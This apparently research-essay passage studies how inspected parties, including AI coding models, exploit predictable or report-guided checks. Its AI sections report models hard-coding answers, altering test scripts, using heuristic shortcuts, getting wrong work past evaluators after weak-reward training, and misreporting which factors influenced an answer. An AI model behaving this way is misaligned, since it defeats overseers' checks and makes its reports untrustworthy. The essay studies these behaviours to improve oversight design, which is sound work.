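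Some reports were misleading even though the model wasn't rewarded for misleading. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on a maths test and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John. It had rated gender at 0, but its answer changed when the verifier changed the candidates' gender. A verifier using the proportional rule would never check a factor rated 0, whether the model was hiding something or was wrong about itself.

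### What carries over to placed errors

The same basic weakness applies when the chance of inspecting a segment depends on what the model says about it, because the model can lower that chance by changing what it says. A minimum chance of inspection limits how far the model can lower it.

The incentives differ, though. In the factor game, an honest model has a reason to avoid checks only because of estimation noise, which more replacements can reduce. A model that has placed an error has a reason to steer checks away from it, and that reason gets stronger as the checks become more accurate.

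For the same reason, the 10% figure doesn't carry over. A small floor can be enough in the factor game because the model gives up very little by being honest. In a 40-segment report with 8 readings, a 10% floor gives an unflagged segment only a 2% chance of a reading. The deterrence condition in the previous section would then require the loss from a caught error to exceed 49 times the gain from a missed one. Even if two of the eight readings were random, the loss would have to exceed 19 times the gain. The same calculation applies to the hidden random review described in that section.

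Training could produce a similar gap without any strategy on the model's part. Suppose graders read the segments a model flags and lower its reward for each error they find. The model can then raise its reward by making fewer errors or by flagging fewer of them, and flagging fewer may be easier to learn. This is an inference from the incentives, since Zhang and colleagues didn't train models this way or test where they put errors. The experiments covered below, on models that can see part of a check, come closer to testing it.

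### When the report can safely guide the check

Economists have studied inspection guided by the inspected party's own report for decades, and they often find that it is the best policy. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a firm that knows its own earnings and an investor who can learn them only through a costly audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract works like a bond. The firm either pays a fixed amount or reports that it can't, which triggers an audit.

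Suppose the fixed payment is 100. A firm that earned 150 gains nothing by claiming it earned 120, because it owes 100 either way. If it claims it earned only 60, the audit exposes the lie. The firm can avoid an audit only by paying the full 100. Townsend also shows that auditing a random portion of low claims can do better than auditing all of them.

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, reach a similar result for a tax collector. In an efficient scheme, people who report more wealth pay more tax and face fewer audits, and those who report the most are never audited. An honest taxpayer is never worse off after an audit and may get a rebate. The favored-agent rule in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) applies the same idea to giving away a single good. A default recipient gets the good without inspection if everyone else's claim is low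 enough, and nobody gains by lying.

Peer grading is closer to the factor game because the checks are noisy. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies students who grade an assignment as good or bad. Grading honestly takes effort, so a student may guess instead. A teaching assistant sometimes grades the assignment too, and a student earns a reward only if her grade is compared with the assistant's and the two agree.

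Suppose 80% of assignments are good, everyone who looks at one judges it correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort. A lazy student who always writes "good" agrees with the assistant 74% of the time. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the grade, half of all grades must be checked to make honest grading worthwhile. If it does, checking only 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "bad" ones is enough, according to Zarkoob and colleagues' formulas. A student who always writes "good" then seldom earns the reward, because that grade is seldom checked.

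With three students per assignment, this reduces the chance that the assistant has to grade it from 50% to 18%. With ten students, the chance is 23%, because a "bad" grade from at least one of them is more likely. The proof covers only two possible grades and assumes that the instructor knows how common each is. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a system for running peer grading, chooses its spot checks uniformly at random by default, though instructors can target high grades instead.

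These schemes work because avoiding a check costs the reporter something, or because an honest reporter has no reason to avoid one.

| Setting | Report that attracts the fewest checks | What that report costs | What a check means for an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend's bond | "I can pay in full" | The full payment | A lower payment |
| Border and Sobel's tax | High wealth | The highest tax | No loss, and perhaps a rebate |
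| Zarkoob and colleagues' grading | The more common grade | Fewer chances of a reward | The only chance of a reward |
| Zhang and colleagues' proportional rule | "This factor didn't matter" | Nothing | A loss from noise |
| Reading only flagged segments | "I'm confident about this" | Nothing | A loss if it finds an accidental error |

The tax and bond models also assume that an audit always finds the truth. Border and Sobel note that if audits were imperfect and people differed in what they knew about the chance of a lie being exposed, some might prefer to avoid an audit. Their scheme also depends on commitment, as the Stackelberg models above do. A reviewer who sets a floor on random checks needs to commit to it too, because after months of clean results she will be tempted to spend those readings on flagged segments.

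She could try to deter errors in segments the model calls certain by penalizing those errors more heavily. With two random readings and six flagged ones, she reads each flagged segment with probability 80%, so a penalty of just over a quarter of the gain deters the model from placing an error there. In an unflagged segment, the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain. But a penalty that large also falls on honest mistakes, so the model may respond by flagging almost everything, which would make its flags much less useful for deciding where to read.

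## Field studies of people under predictable and unpredictable inspection

The theory so far assumes that inspected parties predict where checks will fall and act on that. Researchers have tested this on fish vendors in Chile, drivers in India and polluters in the United States. In the Chilean and Indian studies, which were randomized trials, unpredictable checks worked better than predictable ones. In the American study, the air was slightly cleaner on days when anyone could know the monitors were running. The Chilean trial also suggests that people learn from repeated visits what inspectors overlook, which random selection can't prevent.

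### Fish vendors in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a trial that randomized how the national fish service enforced the 2015 ban in 280 street markets across five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago. Vendors in these markets belong to circuits, groups that travel together and usually set up in each market twice a week. The service inspected 83 of the 106 circuits. When inspectors found illegal hake, they could confiscate it and impose a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings for an average vendor.

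In 39 of the inspected circuits, the visits followed a fixed schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random from week to week without changing the number of visits. They also randomly assigned 34 circuits to two visits a week and 49 to one.

The fish service's records couldn't show how much hake was on sale, because vendors might be hiding it from inspectors. The researchers therefore sent mystery shoppers, who asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers didn't know which markets were under inspection, and the inspectors didn't know about the study.

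The table compares inspected circuits with those that received neither inspections nor a separate information campaign. Its figures cover hake in any form, including hidden fish. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of inspection | Change in the share of stalls offering hake (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6.0 | −22 to +10 |
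| Unpredictable days | −19.2 | −38 to −1 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 | −26 to +12 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 | −34 to +1 |

The trial is good evidence that unpredictability helped, because the difference between predictable and unpredictable days is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.036). The wide ranges leave the size of that difference very uncertain, though. The trial is only weak evidence that extra visits made things worse, because the difference between one and two visits a week could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

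Predictable visits seem to have lost their effect because vendors kept selling where the inspectors didn't go. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak compared vendors who had received the same number of visits. In the second half of the month, those who had seen inspectors in several markets and on several weekdays cut their sales by 9 percentage points more than those who had always seen them in the same market on the same day. Individual vendors also sold more hake, and were less likely to hide it, in the markets where they hadn't met an inspector. They were more likely to close their stalls in the markets that inspectors visited.

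This is the closest result in these studies to errors collecting in unread segments. However, the comparison isn't randomized. The fish service chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience, so the visited markets may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Sales could also have moved to circuits with no inspections, which would have made the inspections look more effective than they were. The researchers found little sign of this. Uninspected markets near an inspected one, or with the same suppliers as one, sold no more hake than other uninspected markets.

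### What each visit taught the vendors

Vendors had two main ways of avoiding a fine. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler behind their price board. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it had been frozen in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake, and many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh.

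In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold supposedly frozen hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. The shoppers found neither practice in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometers from an inspected one. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls still selling hake were hiding or "freezing" it, and after a fourth visit virtually all were.

These tactics made enforcement look more successful than it was. Inspections reduced visible fresh hake on display by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen fish, the reduction was 13.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

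Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the pattern with a model in which each visit teaches a vendor two things. It raises her estimate of how often inspectors come, which makes selling less attractive, and it shows her what they check, which makes selling safer. She then compares three options:

- selling openly, which is worth v − Ωθ
- selling secretly, which is worth v − Ωθ(1 − g) − c
- not selling, which is worth zero

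Here v is her gain from selling, Ω the fine, θ her estimate of the chance of a visit, g the chance that hiding the fish saves her from a fine, and c the cost of hiding it.

In their simulations, the average gain is 1, the fine is 18, hiding costs 0.1, and g rises with experience to 0.7. A vendor with an average gain and no experience sells only if she expects a visit less than 5.6% of the time (1/18). Once she knows what inspectors overlook, she sells if she expects a visit less than 16.7% of the time (0.9 / (18 × 0.3)), so inspectors would have to come three times as often to deter her. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't estimates of how Chilean vendors behaved.

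More frequent visits speed up both kinds of learning. In the simulations, frequent visits reduce sales faster at first, then do worse than infrequent visits between about the 12th and 24th periods, and do better again in the long run. The case for less frequent visits therefore applies to short campaigns, such as a month-long ban. The trial data fit the first part of this pattern. The two groups behaved similarly early in September, but by the end of the month, vendors who received two visits a week were selling more than those visited less often. The researchers hadn't specified their tests of the learning model in advance, which is another reason to treat the frequency result as tentative.

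A reviewer could face the same problem even if she chooses segments at random, because each set of comments she gives can teach the model which errors she tends to miss. Suppose she reads 8 of 40 segments and notices 70% of the errors in them, which gives her a 14% chance of catching any given error. If the model learns from her comments that she rarely checks units or dates, and then makes only errors that she notices 30% of the time, her chance falls to 6%. Doubling her reading to 16 segments would raise it only to 12%, still below the original 14%.

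Unpredictable inspection isn't always best in the model, either. If there are too few inspectors to deter sales in two markets, the best long-run policy is to concentrate on one of them. Lazear similarly argues for announcing checks when enforcement is limited.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tested a campaign that involved no inspections. The fish service sent residents letters, flyers and posters asking them not to buy hake in September. Where it ran only this campaign, the share of stalls offering hake fell by 13.1 percentage points, about as much as under inspection, though this estimate is also imprecise. No vendor in those markets hid or "froze" fish. The campaign worked by making hake less profitable to sell, so it gave vendors no reason to learn how to avoid a fine.

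### Drunk-driving checkpoints in India

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, ran a similar comparison with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. According to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the study covered 183 police stations in 11 districts. The researchers randomly chose 123 stations to run checkpoints with breath tests and used the other 60 for comparison. Each of the 123 either kept its checkpoint in the best location or rotated it among three. The researchers also randomized the campaign's intensity.

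Banerjee and colleagues report that where police rotated their checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed in one place made no significant difference. According to an earlier abstract with the same title (Banerjee et al., 2017), these figures cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. J-PAL gives larger reductions of 29% and 30% for the rotating checkpoints, but the smaller figures are safer to use because they come from the researchers' own abstract.

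Accident counts measure the harm itself, whereas the number of drunk drivers caught can mislead, because a checkpoint that drivers avoid would catch few of them and could look like a success. But accident counts don't show which roads individual drivers took. J-PAL suggests that drivers took other routes to avoid the fixed checkpoints. Banerjee and colleagues support this reading with a statistical model in which drivers learn where the police are, and they find clear evidence that drivers learned and responded strategically.

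Rotation may also have moved some of the harm. Daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% around the rotating checkpoints compared with the stations that had none. J-PAL thinks some people may have started drinking earlier in the day. Even so, rotating checkpoints reduced overall accidents and deaths more than fixed ones did.

Banerjee et al. used the estimated model to design a better policy, which would put half the checks on roads that had less offending to begin with. The reasoning is the same as in the four-segment example above, since drivers can move to those roads once they know where the police are.

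This adjustment takes time, so fixed checks may sometimes have an advantage. In a revised version of the paper, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) suggest that if people are slow to learn about enforcement, police could first concentrate on the most productive location. Similarly, a reviewer could read the segments that matter most until a model has had a chance to learn her habit. But the fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan had no significant effect during the trial, so any advantage there was probably short-lived.

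The Indian and Chilean results differ on whether more frequent checks work better. According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a review of the Indian trial for people who work on crime policy, rotating checkpoints worked better two or three times a week than once. One possible explanation is that drivers learn less than vendors about escaping punishment from extra checks, because hiding a fish from an inspector takes practice and there is little to learn about beating a breath test. But the Chilean difference could be due to chance, so the two results may not really conflict.

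### Air pollution on unwatched days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors run by state and local agencies to decide whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. Counties that fail face costly controls on industry and may lose federal highway money. Many monitors collect particles on a filter, and a technician has to visit the site for every sample. To save money, the EPA let many of these monitors run only one day in six. It published the dates a year ahead, so polluters could know exactly which days would be sampled, as well as how often.

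*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particles around these monitors, at 1,193 sites, on all six days of the cycle. Nobody randomized the schedule, but a six-day cycle works almost as well. It passes through every day of the week, and neither weather nor business normally follows it, so a regular dip in pollution on monitored days is hard to explain except as a response to monitoring.

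| Where and when | How much higher pollution was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Sites that ran one day in six | 1.6% |
| The same sites, when the previous month's average exceeded the annual limit | Over 7% |
| Sites that ran one day in three | 0.3%, not significant |
| Sites that ran every day, using the six-day calendar | 0.2%, not significant |
| 490 one-in-six sites, before they closed | 2.1% |
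| The same 490 sites, after they closed | −0.1%, not significant |

The result for sites that ran every day is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 1.6%. The closures are more convincing because the EPA's calendar continued after a monitor closed, so Zou could compare the same days in the same places before and after. If the satellite or the weather had caused the gap, it should have remained after the closures. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no national limit.

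The gap seems to have arisen because polluters held pollution down on monitored days rather than shifting it to the other five. Zou estimates that after monitors closed, pollution rose by 2.4% on the days that had been monitored and by 0.9% on the other five, an increase that isn't distinguishable from zero. If polluters had been shifting emissions to those five days, pollution on them should have fallen after the closures.

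As in the earlier training example, the checks improved the part they covered and left the rest unchanged. The harm comes from treating the checked part as representative of the whole. If pollution averages 100 on monitored days and 101.6 on the other five days of each six-day cycle, the monitored average is about 1.3% below the true average of 101.3. With a 7% gap, it is about 5.5% below, which could decide whether a county near the limit passes.

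The large gap when pollution was high suggests that people responded mainly when a violation was likely. Individual factories rarely know a county's recent readings and would have little reason to coordinate, so Zou looked at local governments. Many of them issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Across 6,232 such warnings, governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, too few to explain the whole gap, but it is direct evidence that some officials timed their actions to the monitoring schedule.

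Zou points out that random monitoring days, seemingly the natural remedy, would be hard to staff at short notice because each sample needs a visit and laboratory work. The EPA could instead draw random dates at the start of each year, but local agencies would need to know the dates to run the monitors and might reveal them to polluters. More frequent monitoring may be easier to arrange, and the small gap at sites monitored one day in three suggests it would help. But Zou mentions a further analysis in which such sites had a significant gap when they were far from any daily monitor.

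### Gaps at monitors with no scheduled days off

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found larger gaps, though with weaker methods. It covers 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher when one-in-three monitors were off and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. The result for one-in-six monitors was inconclusive. This is nearly the reverse of Zou's pattern, in which the clear gap was at the one-in-six sites.

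The gap at daily sites is hard to reconcile with the simplest strategic explanation, that factories use the calendar to plan around a monitor's days off. A daily monitor has no scheduled days off and stops only when something interrupts it, such as a fault or maintenance.

The people who run air pollution monitors may switch them off when they expect bad air. States can usually miss up to 25% of a monitor's scheduled readings in a quarter without penalty. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined 1,359 monitors that should run continuously. They checked whether each was more likely to stop when the local government had issued a pollution warning, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City produced about a third fewer readings than usual on warning days.

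This would be closer to report-steered inspection than to a predictable schedule, because the inspected party influences which days the inspector sees. But EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a coming pollution episode. Readings would then be missing on the worst days even if nobody meant to hide anything. The average would be too low in either case.

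The 4% difference could also come from the analysis. The Inspector General's calculation compares days when monitors were on and off without adjusting for other factors, such as season or location. If monitors in dirtier places broke down more often, a gap would appear without any change in behavior. The evaluation also included wildfire days, which the EPA normally excludes. It used modeled pollution levels that drew partly on monitor readings, so the modeled level near a site might change just because its monitor was off.

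The EPA Office of Inspector General also tested sites one by one, which removes the effect of fixed differences between places. Of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air when they were off, and 17 had significantly better air. Of 609 daily sites, 22 (3.6%) had worse air and 24 had better air. Because the differences at daily sites had no consistent direction, their average gap is poor evidence of concealment. The imbalance among intermittent sites is much stronger evidence, although the Inspector General doesn't claim that anyone acted improperly at any particular site.

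At 31 of the 173 sites with worse air when the monitors were off, the gap was large enough to turn a pass into a fail under the 2024 limit. The Inspector General recommended restricting the schedule to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and regularly screening sites against other sources of data, such as satellites. The EPA agreed to both. In December 2024 it decided to stop publishing future schedules, and it promised a screening tool by the end of January 2026. But it said that its own analyses didn't support the findings. The Inspector General replied that the agency hadn't shared those analyses.

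Withdrawing the calendar removes the easiest way to learn the schedule, but a regular cycle is still predictable. Anyone who sees a technician collect a filter can count forward in steps of three or six days, as under the every-fifth rule. Local governments also still receive the schedule, and Zou found that they timed their warnings to it.

A polluter may not need to know the monitoring schedule if it can see a monitor's readings as they come in. The Inspector General describes a company that received data from Texas every five minutes in 2017. A news organization reported an allegation that the company used the data to change its emissions and reduce the pollution a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma later withdrew similar access from another of the company's plants after receiving a complaint.

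### How far the comparison with AI models goes

All three main studies used evidence from outside the inspections, which came from mystery shoppers, accident counts and satellites. Inspections alone would have shown only empty displays and clean filters. A reviewer who always reads the first 8 segments has the same problem and can get outside evidence only by having someone read the others occasionally. A gap between checked and unchecked work can also be hard to detect. Zou needed about 685,000 satellite observations to measure the average gap of 1.6%, although a model that put all its errors in unread segments would be much easier to expose.

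In most of these studies, people chose when to comply rather than where. A factory that cuts its emissions on monitored days is more like a model that behaves well during testing than a model that chooses which segment to put an error in. The Chilean markets and Indian roads are better comparisons because vendors and drivers could choose among places. But those places were separate, whereas a report's segments depend on each other, so someone reading one segment may notice an error in another.

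Adapting to inspections also had drawbacks for people. Vendors who hid their hake lost passing customers, and drivers who avoided a checkpoint had to take another route. In Zou's data, the largest gaps tended to occur in counties with many wood-product factories, which may be able to change their output from day to day more easily because they usually run at about 60% of capacity. Zou found no similar link with power plants, which often run around the clock. A model can put an error in segment 30 instead of segment 3 with almost no effort, so it could respond more strongly than people do if it can tell which segments are likely to go unread.

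The number of people involved matters too. Zou's 1.6% is an average over places that responded strongly and places that hardly responded at all. If a single model writes every report a reviewer receives, its tendencies affect all of them. Models may also learn differently from people. Each Chilean vendor could learn only from a few visits and from what other vendors told her. (Some vendors in uninspected markets near inspected ones also hid or "froze" hake, which suggests that vendors shared information across markets.) Training can combine feedback on thousands of outputs, but afterward a model that keeps no record of past reviews learns nothing from new ones.

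The people in these studies had a lot to lose. A Chilean vendor risked two weeks' earnings, and an American county risked years of tighter regulation. Much of the benefit of unpredictable checks came from deterring violations. If a model loses nothing when a reviewer corrects its error, we have little reason to expect the drop in violations that Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak saw among the vendors.

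## Experiments on AI models that can see part of the check

Coding agents can often see some of the tests their programs will face, so they are useful for studying AI models that can predict part of a check. If a program passes the visible tests but fails held-out tests, which the agent never saw, it has errors that the visible tests don't cover.

Several experiments have found such flaws, sometimes in large numbers. But the results are hard to interpret, because a model that exploits the visible tests can get the same scores as one that honestly fixes every flaw those tests reveal but can't find the rest.

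### Thirty programs, each with two sets of tests

The lookup-table "compiler" described at the start came from SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026. SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, a skeleton of the program and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering a single feature.

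The held-out tests, an average of 93 per task, combine those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test requires all three in one query. The specification given to agents states that people will combine features this way. Each task has a reference solution that passes both sets of tests.

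Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

The experiments included about 2,000 trials with three coding tools, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, paired with several other models. Every model could reach a near-perfect visible score, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods for choosing which versions of a program to develop further.

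The worst gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. (The abstract gives 28 and doesn't mention that the figure describes the worst runs.) No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but the largest reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

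Longer programs also had far fewer visible tests for their length. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged about 10 visible tests per thousand lines of reference code, while those over 25,000 lines averaged about 1.2. The trend could therefore come from the sparser tests as well as from the length itself. Zhao and colleagues explain it similarly, saying that the number of places where features interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests.

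### Flaws where features meet

In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns the joined tables contained. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. It could join employees to departments and group rows, but it couldn't group employees by a column from the departments table.

Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate. Like the contradictions between segments discussed earlier, it shows only when someone checks the parts together.

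The lookup table's 97-point gap is the extreme case. The genuine compiler that the automated search rejected scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones, so the gap would have been 10 points if the search had kept it. The size of the gap therefore depends on how people select among an agent's programs, as well as on what the agent writes.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a much larger compiler, with 186,000 lines of code, that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. Its developers had used a standard collection of over 900 test programs, all of them valid C, and had never used SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all of its failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments.

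This is a clear example of flaws accumulating in behavior that a check doesn't cover, with no sign of concealment. The developers' tests never included invalid programs, so nothing prompted anyone to fix how the compiler handled them. The 14.5-point gap may understate the problem, because half of the held-out tests came from the collection the compiler had already passed.

### Lack of skill or exploitation

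An agent that keeps working until it passes every visible test will have fixed the flaws those tests reveal. Any remaining flaws must be ones the visible tests don't detect, even if the agent never tried to exploit the tests. We would therefore expect a gap between the visible and hidden test scores from an honest programmer of limited skill.

Such a gap can appear even when the program's author couldn't see the tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined AI-written fixes for real bugs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed AI-generated tests that weren't used in writing them, but 50 of those fixes (21.8%) failed the project's own tests. With GPT-4o, 33% of such fixes failed. Weak tests can cause this gap as easily as weak fixes can.

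*SWE-ABS* (2026) found a similar share. Its stronger tests for the same benchmark rejected 19.8% of 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests. In one case, the original test tried only text passwords, so 25 fixes that failed on other kinds of password passed it. Agents normally can't see the original tests on this benchmark, so these flaws are better explained as ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Both studies cover small changes to existing programs, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from SpecBench's gaps.

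The differences between models are also consistent with a lack of skill. In SpecBench, models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have larger gaps. They passed nearly as many visible tests as the stronger models but far fewer held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at designing a whole program. The increase in the gap with program length has a similar explanation, since *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) concludes that long tasks are harder partly because they require more work.

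Exploitation can show the opposite trend. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models tests that contradicted the written task, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 did so in 54% of cases on one set of tasks. Within the Claude family, however, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. These results are compatible with SpecBench's if the SpecBench gap mostly reflects a lack of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons like these.

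Showing agents more of the check can help separate the explanations. If an agent can combine features but lacks a reason to, visible tests of combinations should close the gap. Zhao and colleagues added such tests and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the fall amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which they take as a sign that the combinations were hard to implement.

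That last inference depends on how the visible score is calculated. If that score includes the added tests, an agent that can't combine features will fail combinations in both sets, and its gap should shrink. If the gap stayed the same, that would suggest the agent had fitted its program to the particular combinations it could see.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) varied whether models could see the tests for existing features while adding a series of new ones to code written either by an agent or by people. The tests for each new feature were always hidden. Seeing the existing tests raised scores by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, but the gap between agent-written and human-written code changed by between −0.4 and +1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence against the idea that visible tests make agents' code worse in ways the tests don't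 catch, but it is limited because the models never saw the tests for the feature they were adding.

The held-out tests can also be at fault. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), two AI judges looked for tests that require details the task never mentions. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, two widely used sets of bug-fixing problems. When one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, loosened the requirements on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 fixes that had failed now passed. Zhao and colleagues wrote their held-out tests to avoid this problem, but a reference solution that passes them shows only that they can be passed, not that an honest programmer could work out every requirement from the specification.

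*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes SpecBench's gap as a difference in test outcomes rather than a direct observation of an agent hard-coding answers or altering tests. This description is safer than "reward hacking", which implies a cause that can't be inferred from the scores. The gap is also a poor measure of overall quality, because a program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero.

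### What turned up when people read the programs

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) checked for exploits more directly. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and ten minutes for each. The agents could read the visible tests, including the expected answers, and could edit the script that ran them. The researchers hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Automatic checks and AI judges flagged suspicious programs, and the researchers reviewed 27 cases by hand.

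They counted hard-coded answers and altered tests as clear exploits. A separate category covers "heuristic" solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. On nine of the problems, which they call ambiguous, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
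|---|---|---|---|
| Clear exploits, 145 ordinary problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solutions, 145 ordinary problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Clear exploits, 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

So clear exploits were rare when an honest solution could pass. They were much more common on the ambiguous problems, some of which were almost impossible to pass honestly, but those percentages represent only four, three and two programs.

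Across the three agents, nine programs for ordinary problems passed all the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Two were clear exploits, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Treating all nine as exploits would have misclassified most of them. The honest attempts each failed only one held-out test, while a program that has memorized the visible tests should fail most of the held-out ones, so the number of failures may be more informative than whether a program failed at all.

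Held-out tests missed some shortcuts too. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, visible and held-out, because the tests included too few of the cases where the shortcut fails. Some programs with hard-coded answers didn't pass the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues got better results from AI judges that read the code, although they expect the judges to do worse on larger programs.

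Nine programs out of 435 is about 2%, far below the failure rates in SpecBench. Gabor and colleagues used smaller tasks, but how they chose the hidden tests probably matters as well. They hid tests at random, so the visible ones covered the same kinds of cases, and a program that passed one set had a good chance of passing the other. SpecBench's visible tests leave out combinations, much as a reviewer who reads only the first 8 segments leaves out the rest.

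Gabor and colleagues also compared models in a common setup and found that, among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited tests less often. They caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the more capable models may still exploit tests on harder problems.

### What changes when a model trains against a weak check

Training one model against a weak check and seeing what changes is more informative than comparing different models. Models vary in both skill and how much they exploit the check, so comparing them doesn't separate the two very well.

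In an early example from 2024, Wen and colleagues tested programs and answers to questions about long passages. Each answer came with an argument for why it was right. Evaluators had 3 minutes to check an answer and 10 to check a program. After training on rewards that imitated human judgment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. The share of outputs that were correct barely changed.

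The incorrect programs were harder to read after training. They had fewer helper functions (small, separately named pieces of code) and more tangled loops and conditions. They also had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote.

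The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they didn't try any less hard. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on true correctness, using the full set of tests for programs. It became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests the weak reward was the cause. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

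A later paper, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), found that training can also make outright exploitation more common. Models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. They wrote both the solution and the file that tested it, so they could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the test. The researchers could always check the arithmetic themselves, so they had an exact count of cheating.

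Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these examples happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model that hadn't cheated before cheated over 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

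They next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems, each with up to three visible tests. An AI monitor looked for programs that copied answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share it flagged rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards in one model, and from 3% to 38% in another. Agreement between the monitor and human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

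Khalifa and colleagues state that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of exploitation, because ordinary mistakes produce the same result. That is why they used a monitor. Their figures are shares of the programs that passed, so they would also rise if training made a model worse at passing honestly. But loss of skill alone is unlikely to explain an increase from 4% to 41%, since without any new exploits the number of honest passes would have to fall by more than 90%.

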